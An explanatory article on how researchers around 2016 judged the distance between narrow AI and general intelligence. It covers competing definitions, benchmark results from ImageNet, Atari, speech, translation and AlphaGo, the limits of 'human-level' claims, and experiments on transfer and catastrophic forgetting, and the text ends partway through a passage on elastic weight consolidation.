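# How far AI was from general intelligence, as researchers judged it around 2016

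## What "narrow" and "general" AI meant around 2016

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to make machines do mental tasks that people do, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or choosing a move in a board game. In the mid-2010s, researchers called a system narrow if someone had built or trained it for one task or a small family of tasks. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meant a hypothetical system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. All working systems were narrow. Between 2012 and 2017, however, several matched or outperformed people at labelling photographs, playing video games and playing Go, and researchers and then governments began to ask how far off general AI might be. The answers depended a good deal on what people meant by general AI.

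### How the systems learned

Most of the new systems were built with machine learning. In the older "expert system" approach, programmers interviewed specialists and wrote their rules into code, whereas machine learning starts from data. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report, gives the example of a company that wants to catch fraudulent log-ins. The company collects past log-ins, marks each one as fraudulent or genuine, and splits the collection into a training set and a test set. It then picks a model, which is a mathematical structure with adjustable parameters. An objective function scores each setting of the parameters, chiefly by how well the model's answers fit the training set, and training is the search for a setting with a good score. The company then tries the model on the test set to see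 whether it also works on log-ins that were not used in training.

In deep learning the model is a neural network, a large set of simple units in layers. Each unit combines the numbers it receives into one output and passes that on. When the input is a photograph, the first layer may respond to simple patterns, the second to patterns of those patterns, and so on up to a label such as "cat". The knobs are the strengths of the connections between units, often millions of them. Nobody sets these by hand. An algorithm called backpropagation works out, for each connection strength w, how the error E would change if w changed slightly, and training then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

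w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

Here η is a small number that fixes the size of the step. Training repeats this over a very large number of examples.

The idea was decades old by 2010. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a study by a group of scientific advisers for the US Department of Defense, traces its sudden success to two developments that crossed a threshold together. One was the graphics processor, a chip made for drawing images that performs many simple multiplications at once. Training a network consists mostly of such multiplications, so researchers could now train much larger networks with more layers. The other was the supply of large labelled datasets, which the web had made possible. Both were needed, because a big network trained on few examples tends to memorise them, and a slow computer cannot get through millions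 of examples in a useful time. The National Science and Technology Council counts better learning algorithms as a third cause. It also reports that the best program's error rate on ImageNet, a contest in classifying photographs, fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015. People err about 5 percent of the time by one measure.

Reinforcement learning suits problems where no one can supply the right answer for each case but a score is available. The learner observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. In deep Q-learning, the method behind the Atari-playing program that the London company DeepMind published in 2015, a neural network estimates a quantity Q(s, a): the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step, training moves the estimate towards

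r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Once the estimates are good, playing well is easy: choose the action with the highest Q.

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) class this method as model-free because the network learns how to act without learning how the game works. A model-based learner first learns what each action does and then plans with that knowledge, which makes it more flexible when the goal changes. Every Q value is a sum of rewards from one particular goal, so a new goal makes the old values useless, but knowledge of what each action does stays true and can be used for the new goal at once.

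DeepMind used the same algorithm and settings for 49 Atari games but trained a new network for each. The learning method was fairly general, but each network played only one game. A good deal of confusion about how "general" the new AI was came from not distinguishing the method from the networks it produced.

### Performing a task and having a competence that transfers

A test set shows whether a model can handle new cases of the same task, but not whether it can transfer what it learned, which means using it to learn or perform another task with less new training.

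Go shows the difference. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, normally of 19 by 19 lines, and try to surround territory. DeepMind's AlphaGo played better than the best professionals, and it could not have just memorised its examples, because nearly every game included positions that had never occurred before. Beginners often learn on smaller boards, of 9 by 9 or 13 by 13 lines. A strong player who has only used the full board can play sensibly on these, if not at full strength, because what she knows about surrounding stones does not depend on where the edge is. AlphaGo's networks only accepted a 19 by 19 grid as input, so its developers would have had to reprogram and retrain it for a smaller board.

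*The Othello AI Arena* (2025), which tests programs on unfamiliar Othello boards, gives a small example of what a person carries over to a new game. A graduate student who was good at chess but knew little Othello started with rules of thumb, such as securing the corners early, and then adjusted them to fit the rules he or she discovered. This was one experienced player, so the example doesn't show how common or strong such transfer is.

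The board-size example is now out of date. KataGo, a later Go program, can play on boards from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19 because its designers trained it on games at each of those sizes. The experiments in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) cover that whole range. KataGo could be described as having several skills, or as having one skill at a somewhat bigger task. How narrow a system looks depends partly on where the observer draws the boundary of a task, and researchers in 2016 had no agreed rule for drawing it.

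A reviewer of Lake and colleagues' paper doubted that it was fair to compare the Atari network with people. A person who meets a new game has years of experience with other games and problems, while the network began from nothing, so the two were solving different tasks. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that machines should face the kind of task that people face. The exchange left open whether the systems of 2016 were narrow because of how they learned or because of how little else they had been trained on, and the two explanations led to quite different expectations.

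### The period's definitions of advanced AI

The National Science and Technology Council described narrow AI by its applications, such as strategic games, translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition. It added that narrow AI was a set of separate problems, each of which seemed to need some methods of its own. It described general AI as a hypothetical future system whose behaviour is "at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks".

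JASON described AGI as a research area that aims at machines able to "successfully perform any task that a human might do". Elsewhere the same study narrows this to any *intellectual* task, a wording it takes from Wikipedia, and adds the ability to sustain long-term goals and intent. A system that could answer any question a person can, yet had no lasting aims, would meet the Council's definition but not JASON's fuller one.

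Survey designers needed a term that respondents would not dispute. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) avoided "human-level intelligence" because it provoked resistance and "artificial general intelligence" because readers linked it to a particular camp. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that could practise "most human professions" at least as well as a typical human. One expert still replied that he or she could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should have specified "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions in which most people work.

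Grace, Salvatier and colleagues' *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), based on a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, kept the term HLMI but defined it more strictly. Under its definition, HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey also asked some respondents about the full automation of labour, the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and at lower cost. The two questions are logically almost equivalent, but respondents gave very different dates for them.

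Superintelligence is the term of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, the second of the two survey authors, for an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a term of another sort for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Transformative AI is AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He also gave a more detailed version, which a system can satisfy in any of three ways:

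- It can do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It is itself the driving technology, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Roughly, then, the terms run from least to most demanding as follows.

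| Term | How much it must cover | Standard of comparison | Condition on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI (Karnofsky) | No fixed breadth | Effect on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution | Only in the version about jobs |
| HLMI (Müller and Bostrom) | Most human professions | A typical human | None |
| General AI (National Science and Technology Council) | The full range of cognitive tasks | A person | None |
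| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Every task | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | Virtually all domains of interest | Far beyond humans | None |

The order is only approximate. Transformative AI is at the top because a system could qualify through one powerful ability, such as in a single important area of science, while lacking most human abilities. But the term refers to an effect on the world, while the others refer to abilities. A machine that could do most professions but cost a thousand times the human wage would count as HLMI under Müller and Bostrom's definition, yet it might transform very little. Karnofsky claimed only that transformative AI was "for the most part" less restrictive than the other terms.

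Physical work complicates the middle of the table. Plumbing and nursing are professions, and a system with every human cognitive ability but no hands could not practise them. A system could therefore qualify as General AI without meeting even the weaker definition of HLMI, although General AI covers more cognitive abilities. "Every task" in the 2016 survey also includes physical work.

General AI and the survey's HLMI also differ in a less obvious way. The Council had in mind a single system with a person's range of abilities. The survey's definition refers to machines in the plural, so a large enough collection of narrow machines could satisfy it if each did its own job better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues meant their definition to capture what others called general AI, and many respondents probably read it that way. Taken literally, though, it measures how much work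 machines can take over and doesn't require any one of them to transfer what it knows to other tasks.

Superintelligence requires a far greater margin over people than the survey's HLMI does, but it has no condition on price and allows exceptions, so neither strictly implies the other. When Müller and Bostrom asked how soon superintelligence might follow HLMI, they changed the wording again, to a machine that far surpasses every human in *most* professions, which is somewhat less broad than Bostrom's definition.

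### Breadth, missing abilities and years

Much of the discussion did not separate how broad existing systems were from what they lacked and how many years remained before general AI. Only the question of breadth had a firm answer. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), by a seventeen-member panel based at Stanford University, found that no "general purpose" AI existed. Systems shared research and technologies, but each application took years of focused work and had to be built separately. People who expected general AI soon did not dispute this.

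There was no such agreement about what was missing. White House officials asked researchers how to recognise that general AI was getting closer, and the answers fell into three groups, according to the government's report. *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, reproduces the passage. Some researchers expected single systems to take on gradually broader and less structured tasks. One milestone they suggested was a robot that could do the whole range of routine housecleaning as well as a person. Others looked for methods to merge, so that one technique would handle problems that had previously required several. A third group thought that reaching general AI depended on overcoming particular technical obstacles, and they named transfer learning most often.

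To estimate the years until general AI from the narrowness of existing systems, researchers also needed a view about what was missing. If general AI required many separate inventions, narrow systems were a sign that it was far off, but if it required only one, the wait could have been long or short. The National Science and Technology Council reasonably warned that success at one task was not a reason to imagine machines with much broader abilities. But inferring a long wait from narrowness also needs support. In its main text, the Council goes in three sentences from a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI to the view that general AI was at least decades off. The support it gives in between is the poor record of earlier attempts to extend narrow solutions, which is evidence about the methods people had already tried.

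Differences in definition could also look like disagreements about timing. The Council's covering letter called broadly applicable machine intelligence very unlikely within 20 years. Five months earlier, Karnofsky had put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more. The two views were compatible because transformative AI, as he defined it, did not have to be broadly applicable.

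### Events from 2012 to 2017

- 2012: Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton nearly halved the previous best error rate on ImageNet with a deep network.
- November 2012 to May 2013: Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts, and 170 people replied.
- 2014: Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. In the autumn the One Hundred Year Study began.
- January 2015: Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter on the benefits and dangers of AI.
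- 2015: DeepMind published its Atari results in *Nature*.
- 2016: DeepMind described AlphaGo in *Nature*, and in March the program beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.
- 3 May to 28 June 2016: Grace and colleagues ran their survey, with 352 respondents from the authors at two leading machine learning conferences, NIPS and ICML. Karnofsky's post on transformative AI appeared on 6 May.
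- 24 May to 7 July 2016: the White House held five public workshops on AI.
- September 2016: the One Hundred Year Study released its first report.
- 12 October 2016: the White House released *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*.
- January 2017: JASON completed its study. A new version of AlphaGo won 60 online games against top professionals, and in May AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, as *FML-based Dynamic Assessment Agent for Human-Machine Cooperative System on Game of Go* (2017) records.
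- Later in 2017: DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games to copy.

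## What the best systems could do, one task at a time

In October 2016 Microsoft researchers added speech transcription to the list of tasks at which machines had reportedly matched people. That same year, the best programs did badly on a test of common sense and on science questions written for thirteen-year-olds. Anyone judging how far off general AI was had to account for both the successes and the failures.

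### Photographs

The ImageNet contest gave every team about 1.28 million photographs to train on, each with one label from a list of 1,000 categories. The organisers scored the programs on another 100,000 photographs whose labels they kept secret. Their main measure was top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the official label was not among the up to five categories a program could name.

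He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, describe the Microsoft entry that won the 2015 contest with a top-5 error of 3.57 percent. They had found that adding layers could make a network worse. The first guess of a plain 34-layer network was wrong on 28.5 percent of photographs, against 27.9 percent for an 18-layer one. The deeper network also did worse on its own training photographs, so memorisation was not the cause. This was odd, because the extra layers could in principle have passed their input on unchanged. He and colleagues made that easy to learn. If a group of layers ought to turn an input x into H(x), they had the layers compute only the difference, F(x) = H(x) − x, and then added the input back:

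output = F(x) + x

Training now only has to push F(x) to zero for the layers to pass x on unchanged. These shortcuts reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.0 percent and let the team train networks of 152 layers. The idea isn't specific to photographs, and Microsoft's speech researchers used it a year later.

Researchers compared systems with a human error rate of 5.1 percent, from Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reports that an earlier Microsoft system was the first to beat it, with 4.94 percent. The organisers retired the classification contest in 2017, when the winning error was 2.25 percent, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Researchers still use the dataset heavily, although Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, found that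 about 12 percent of the labels in its validation set are wrong and that a third of the photographs need more than one label. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that about 36 percent of the labels are wrong in ImageNet-Hard, a more difficult successor.

### Atari games

DeepMind's deep Q-learning program received only the pixels on the screen and the game score. Each of the 49 networks trained on the equivalent of about 38 days of play. The program stored the result of each move and trained on random samples of these results, a technique called experience replay. Successive screens are nearly identical, so they make poor training examples in order. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance deteriorated severely when DeepMind switched the replay off.

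Atari scores mean nothing across games, since one game hands out points in tens and another in thousands. DeepMind therefore had a professional games tester play as well, and put every result on a common scale:

100 × (program − random play) / (tester − random play)

On this scale, random play scores 0 and the human tester scores 100. DeepMind counted 75 or more as comparable to a person, and its program reached that score on 29 of the 49 games. It scored more than 2,500 on Video Pinball but 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player has to climb ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before earning any points. In 2020 a later DeepMind program, Agent57, passed the human baseline on all 57 games of a standard set that included Montezuma's Revenge.

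### Speech and translation

Switchboard is a collection of telephone calls in which strangers discuss a set topic. Speech researchers measure a transcript of such a call by its word error rate. They count the words that the transcriber substituted (S), deleted (D) or inserted (I) and divide by the number of words N in a reference transcript:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

The February 2017 revision of *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reports word error rates on the Switchboard benchmark of 5.8 percent for Microsoft's system and 5.9 percent for professional transcribers. On CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives, the rates were 11.0 and 11.3 percent. Microsoft trained the system on about 2,000 hours of telephone speech. Several networks estimated which speech sounds were present, several others estimated which words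 were likely in context, and a final stage combined their outputs. Speech researchers have since claimed to surpass human transcribers. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) cites a paper with "Super-Human Performance" in its title.

In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) compared a new neural network with human translators and with Google's existing system, which assembled sentences from translated phrases. Because translation has no single right answer, people fluent in both languages rated the results from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The test used 500 single sentences from Wikipedia and news sites for each of six language pairs. From English to Spanish, the old system averaged 4.89, the network 5.43 and the human translators 5.50. Chinese to English was harder, with scores of 3.69, 4.26 and 4.64 in the same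 order. The public training set for English to French held 36 million sentence pairs, and Google's own training sets were 100 to 1,000 times larger than the public ones.

The paper describes the gain as a reduction in translation errors of more than 60 percent, but the percentages it lists are shares of the gap between the old system and the human translators. For Chinese to English, the old system scored 3.69, the new one 4.26 and the human translators 4.64, so the new system closed 60 percent of that gap. Measured against a perfect score of 6, the same improvement removes only about 25 percent of the shortfall. General-purpose language models have since overtaken dedicated networks of this kind at WMT, the main annual translation contest, though the organisers of its 2024 round still did not consider translation solved.

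### How AlphaGo worked

A program could in theory play Go perfectly by following every possible sequence of moves to the end. With about 250 legal moves in a position and about 150 moves in a game, that is 250^150 sequences, or roughly a 1 followed by 360 zeros. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo reduced this search. It used one neural network to limit the search to promising moves and another to judge many positions without playing them out.

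The policy network suggested moves. DeepMind trained this 13-layer network on 30 million positions from games on an online Go server to predict the human player's next move. It was right 57.0 percent of the time on positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4 percent for the best earlier program. DeepMind also trained a much cruder predictor that was right only 24.2 percent of the time but chose a move in 2 microseconds instead of 3 milliseconds.

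Predicting a person's move is not the same as winning, so the next stage was self-play. A copy of the policy network played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made every move the copy had chosen more likely if it had won and less likely if it had lost. In symbols, with connection strengths ρ and a result z of +1 or −1, the change after move a in position s was

Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

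The improved network beat the original in more than 80 percent of games. It also won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, a good amateur-level program, without looking ahead, although Pachi simulated 100,000 continuations for each move.

The value network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, but successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the games instead of learning to evaluate positions. DeepMind then trained it on 30 million positions from self-play, each taken from a different game. After that, the network's error was almost the same on new positions (0.234) as on its training positions (0.226).

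During a match, AlphaGo combined these parts in a tree search. It simulated many continuations from the current position, and each simulation had four steps:

1. Move down the tree of positions explored so far. At each position s, take the move a with the highest Q(s, a) + u(s, a). Q is the average result of earlier simulations that went through that move. The bonus u is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N counts how often the search has tried it. A promising move gets an early trial, and its bonus then shrinks.
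2. On reaching a position at the edge of the tree, ask the policy network for the probabilities of the moves available there.
3. Judge that position twice. The value network gives an estimate v, and the crude predictor plays the game out at high speed to a result z. The search uses the mixture (1 − λ)v + λz.
4. Update Q and N for every move on the path.

After its search, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often. A version that gave equal weight to the value network's estimates and the results of simulated games won at least 95 percent of its games against versions that used only one of the two. The search also worked better with the network trained to imitate people than with the stronger self-play network. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a variety of good moves, while self-play had concentrated on a single best one.

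AlphaGo, running on one machine with 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics processors, won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. A version using 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. Some parts of AlphaGo were more specific to Go than others.

| Part | Specific to Go | Usable elsewhere | In AlphaGo Zero (2017) |
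|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network | Human game records and board features that designers chose | Training a deep network to imitate experts | No human games, and only the positions of the stones as input |
| Self-play | The rules, and a clear winner | Strengthening choices that led to success | Kept as the only source of training data |
| Value network | Trained on Go positions | Estimating the outcome from the present state | Merged with the policy network |
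| Fast playouts | Small patterns of stones | Estimating an outcome by playing on quickly | Removed |
| Tree search | An exact simulator, since the rules fix the next position | Spending effort on promising options | Kept |

AlphaGo Zero started from random play. At each turn, a search guided by its neural network chose better moves than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to match those choices and to predict the winner, which improved the next search. After three days of training, it beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0, which showed that the human games the earlier version had learned from were not necessary. But AlphaGo Zero still needed known rules, a fixed board and a definite result at the end of every game, and few tasks outside games have all three.

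Go programs have stayed well ahead of professionals since then, but they have odd weaknesses. In 2022 researchers trained programs that regularly beat KataGo by getting it to make serious blunders, even though amateurs can beat those programs.

### Common sense and school science

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a person in conversation. Programs could do well in Turing-test contests by evasion and trickery. A Winograd schema leaves no room for that, because it is a multiple-choice question about a pronoun. The example that gave the test its name, as *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) quotes it, is:

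"The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they [feared/advocated] violence."

In the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" refers to the councilmen, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it refer to the demonstrators. Grammar and word order are the same in both versions, so they don't help. The designers also had to avoid sentences that could be resolved from word statistics. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were carcinogenic" would be a bad question because only pills can be carcinogenic. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) lists both requirements. People resolve a good schema without noticing the ambiguity, and Levesque expected a machine to need the same everyday knowledge about permits, protests and councils.

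At the first contest, in July 2016, a program needed 90 percent to win the $25,000 prize, according to *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022). *Commonsense Knowledge Enhanced Embeddings for Solving Pronoun Disambiguation Problems* (2016), which describes the winning entry, reports four scores of 58.3, 48.3, 45.0 and 31.7 percent. The opening round used single pronoun problems rather than matched pairs, and some had more than two possible answers, so guessing would have scored a little under half. Three of the four programs did about as well as guessing or worse, and none reached the round of true schemas. Large language models passed 90 percent on Winograd schemas in 2019, after further training on similar questions, and researchers now consider the test beaten.

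The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in Seattle, tried a school exam instead. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016) describes the contest, which ran from October 2015 to February 2016 with 780 teams. Teams received 2,500 four-option multiple-choice questions from eighth-grade science to train their programs. For the final test, the institute hid 2,583 real questions among some 18,700 artificial ones so that nobody could answer them by hand and submit the results as a program's work.

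Guessing scores 25 percent, and a plain keyword search of Wikipedia scored 40.7 percent. The three best teams scored between 58.3 and 59.3 percent, relying mainly on search over collections of textbooks, study guides and web pages. The winner, Chaim Linhart, estimated that search alone would have given him up to 55 percent. Part of the rest of his score came from features unrelated to science, such as the length of an answer or the presence of an option like "none of the above".

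Search works well for "How many chromosomes does the human body cell contain?" because some page states the answer. It works badly for a question about what earthquakes tell scientists about the history of the planet. One wrong option, that dinosaurs died out about 65 million years ago, is true and easy to find but does not answer the question. All three winning programs got the question wrong.

The winners thought that scoring 80 percent or more would require reasoning about meaning with scientific knowledge. Three years later, *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) reported that the institute's own program, Aristo, had scored over 90 percent on the eighth-grade exam. This was a different set of questions, and it excluded any that had diagrams or asked for written answers. Most of Aristo's gain came from language models trained on large amounts of text, which were not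 designed to reason about science. Either such models had acquired some of the reasoning the winners had in mind, or the questions required less of it than they seemed to.

### What a "human-level" score meant

A program reaches human level on a benchmark when it makes about as many errors as a particular group of people did, using a particular measure and set of cases. Choosing a different group could change the date at which the program reaches human level by years.

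The 5.1 percent human error rate on ImageNet came from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues had an annotator practise on 500 photographs and then label 1,500 more, with 13 example pictures on the screen for each category. A second annotator practised on only 100, labelled 258, and got 12.0 percent wrong. By that standard, the 2013 contest winner, at 11.7 percent, had already reached human level. On the 204 photographs that both people labelled, at least one of them was right on all but 2.4 percent, and no winning entry went below that until 2017. These comparisons are rough, because the samples are small and two people get more guesses than a program does. But other papers soon left out the details. *Deep Image* (2015), for example, simply gives 5.1 percent as "human recognition performance".

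The program and the first annotator also made different kinds of errors. More than a third of the annotator's errors came from fine distinctions, such as those among the 120 or so breeds of dog on the list, and about a quarter from forgetting that a category existed. The program that Russakovsky and colleagues compared, the 2014 winner, rarely had trouble with breeds. It failed on small or thin objects, photographs with colour filters, and drawings or toys, all of which hardly ever misled the annotator. A program with a lower average error rate than the annotator's is therefore better at a task that includes memorising dog breeds. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* warned that its result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, and that programs still made obvious mistakes with everyday objects.

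In speech recognition, researchers disagreed about how hard the human transcribers had tried. Xiong and colleagues added the test recordings to the weekly workload of a commercial transcription firm without saying they were a test. One person typed each transcript and another corrected it, so the 5.9 percent is the error rate of professionals doing routine work. IBM researchers organised their own transcription and measured a lower human error rate. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) concludes that machines had not yet reached parity on Switchboard and that parity on CallHome was "a distant dream". Microsoft's winning margin on Switchboard was also tiny. The test set has about 21,000 words, so a tenth of a percentage point is about 20 words. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out that the reference transcripts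 were themselves the work of human listeners, so no one could check the results against an independent record of what was said. Go had none of these problems, because the rules decide who has won and AlphaGo's opponent was one of the best players in the world.

The choice of measure matters almost as much. The best single network in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* had a top-5 error of 5.7 percent, close to the human figure, but its first guess was wrong 21.6 percent of the time. Some of those first guesses named another object that really was in the picture, so neither number is clearly the right one. Wu and colleagues found a clearer mismatch when they tuned a translation system to raise its score on BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference translation. The BLEU score rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but the human ratings did not improve, going from 4.46 to 4.44.

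Finally, test cases usually came from the same source as the training data. Researchers tested the Atari networks on the games used in training and Google's translation network on isolated sentences, leaving longer and more difficult texts for later work. The CallHome speech test differed modestly from the training data. It used calls between friends and relatives, while nearly all the speech available for training resembled Switchboard, in which strangers discussed a set topic. The IBM researchers found that moving to CallHome hurt the programs more than it hurt expert transcribers, whereas Xiong and colleagues had seen people and machine get worse by the same amount. The two teams disagreed about whether the machine was less adaptable than people because they compared it with different transcribers.

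A network can score higher on a test like this by reproducing errors in the labels. When Volkov and colleagues corrected ImageNet's labels, the accuracy of general models that handle both text and images rose by 5 to 6 percentage points, while networks trained on labelled images gained at most 1.2 points. A likely reason is that those networks had learned some of the dataset's labelling errors, which had counted as correct answers on the old test.

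## Experiments on whether skills carried over to new tasks

Benchmark scores could not show how broad the new systems' abilities were, so researchers gave networks less training, moved them to a second task, or altered the task slightly after training. Neural networks did poorly in most of these experiments, which ran from 2015 to 2017. What the failures implied about general AI depended on their causes, which were less clear from the results.

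### Practice time on Frostbite

Lake and colleagues compared how much practice people and DeepMind's deep Q-learning network needed to play Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game. The player jumps between moving ice floes to collect pieces of an igloo and must get inside before time runs out. DeepMind's professional tester had practised for about two hours. The network trained for 924 hours of game time and replayed each frame about eight more times on average, but it achieved less than 10 percent of the tester's score.

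Improved versions of the network later reached 83 and then 96 percent of the tester's score, but they still learned slowly. After two hours, the tester's practice time, the version that ended at 83 percent was below 3.5 percent, compared with about 1.5 percent for random play. It reached 19 percent after 116 hours and 46 percent after 231 hours.

Two of the paper's authors tried the game themselves after each watching about two minutes of expert play on YouTube. The tester's average was 4,335 points. One author scored 3,520 after about five minutes of play and 7,810 after fifteen, and the other went from 4,060 to 6,710 in no more than twenty minutes. This was an informal trial of two people who knew what result they wanted, and it compared single games with an average over 30. But the difference in practice time was minutes versus hundreds of hours, so a more careful trial would probably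 not have changed the conclusion.

Part of the difference may come from people's earlier experience, as the paper's reviewer objected. But Frostbite also helps the network by awarding points for each floe. Without those points, the network would have had to complete an igloo by accident before receiving any reward, whereas a person can guess from the picture that the igloo is the goal.

Lake and colleagues also listed eleven new goals that a person could adopt immediately, such as dying as quickly as possible or beating a friend by only a little. They expected the network to need retraining for any of them, and to play terribly if someone changed the colours on the screen. They inferred this from how the network worked and did not test it.

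Practice times have since fallen a great deal. EfficientZero, a program from 2021, learns a model of each game and plans with it. After two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its median score was above the human tester's, though it still learned every game separately.

### Learning a character from one example

MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has about 6,000 training images of each digit. The best networks misread only 0.2 percent of its test images, which is close to human performance. But people can recognise a new character after seeing it once, and Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum built a test of that ability for a 2015 paper in *Science*. Their collection, Omniglot, has 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. The test-taker sees one image of an unfamiliar character and must pick the same character from 20 other images, all from the same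 alphabet but in another person's handwriting.

People chose wrongly 4.5 percent of the time. A standard deep network erred on 13.5 percent, and a network designed for comparing pairs of images on 8.0 percent. The researchers' own program, Bayesian Program Learning, erred on only 3.3 percent. It treats a character as a short set of drawing instructions: which strokes to make, in what order, and where they join. Given an image I, it looks for the instructions ψ that make the following product large:

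P(ψ | I) ∝ P(I | ψ) · P(ψ)

Here P(I | ψ) is the probability that the instructions would produce that image, and P(ψ) is how plausible the instructions are before considering the image. The program learned P(ψ) from recordings of people drawing characters in 30 other alphabets. Because it produces drawing instructions, it can also draw new examples. Human judges who tried to tell its drawings from people's were right about 52 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing.

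The program showed that a machine could learn a concept from one example, which critics of deep learning took as a sign that a different approach was needed. But the researchers had supplied the idea that characters consist of strokes, which is of little use for recognising a dog or playing Frostbite, so the program was about as narrow as the networks it beat. Lake and colleagues also note that, unlike the program, people use a richer set of relations between strokes and can combine several examples, for instance to work out that the bar through a 7 is optional.

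### From one Atari game to the next

Two projects looked for transfer between Atari games. In Actor-Mimic (2015), Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov first trained a separate expert network on each game. They then trained a single network to choose each action with the same probability as the expert for that game. This showed that one set of connection strengths could hold the skills for several games. The researchers also trained a network this way on 13 games and used it as the starting point for learning seven others. This clearly sped up learning on Breakout, Star Gunner and Video Pinball, but helped little or not at all on the other four.

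Progressive networks, from Rusu and colleagues at DeepMind (2016), keep the old network intact and build a new one beside it. Each layer of the new network receives input from its own previous layer and from the corresponding layer of the old network:

new layer = f(W · new previous layer + U · old previous layer)

Training adjusts W and U but doesn't change the old network. The connections in U grow if the old features are useful and can shrink towards zero if they aren't. The method did better than learning from scratch on 8 of 12 new Atari games and worse on two. Performance on the old game doesn't change, but every new game needs another network, with connections to all the previous ones.

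Lake and colleagues described the benefits of transfer in both projects as modest, which seems fair. A person who has played one game where touching an enemy is fatal expects the same in the next, but nothing in these results suggests that the networks carried over that kind of knowledge. The features they shared may have been mostly visual, such as detectors for small moving objects.

### Catastrophic forgetting

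Training one network on several games in turn is also difficult because a network that learns task A and then task B usually loses its ability at A, often very quickly. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because both tasks use the same connection strengths, or weights. Training on B adjusts each weight to reduce the error on B, without accounting for the effect on A.

Mixing examples of both tasks prevents forgetting, since every training step then has to suit both. But a learner that meets tasks one after another would have to store its old experience and keep replaying it, and the amount to store grows with the number of tasks. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues called the lack of a better method "a key barrier to the development of artificial general intelligence" in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016).

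Their own method, elastic weight consolidation, relies on the fact that a large network can usually do a task equally well with many different settings of its weights. One of the good settings for B therefore probably lies close to the setting that training on A produced. To find it, they added a penalty to the error on B:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

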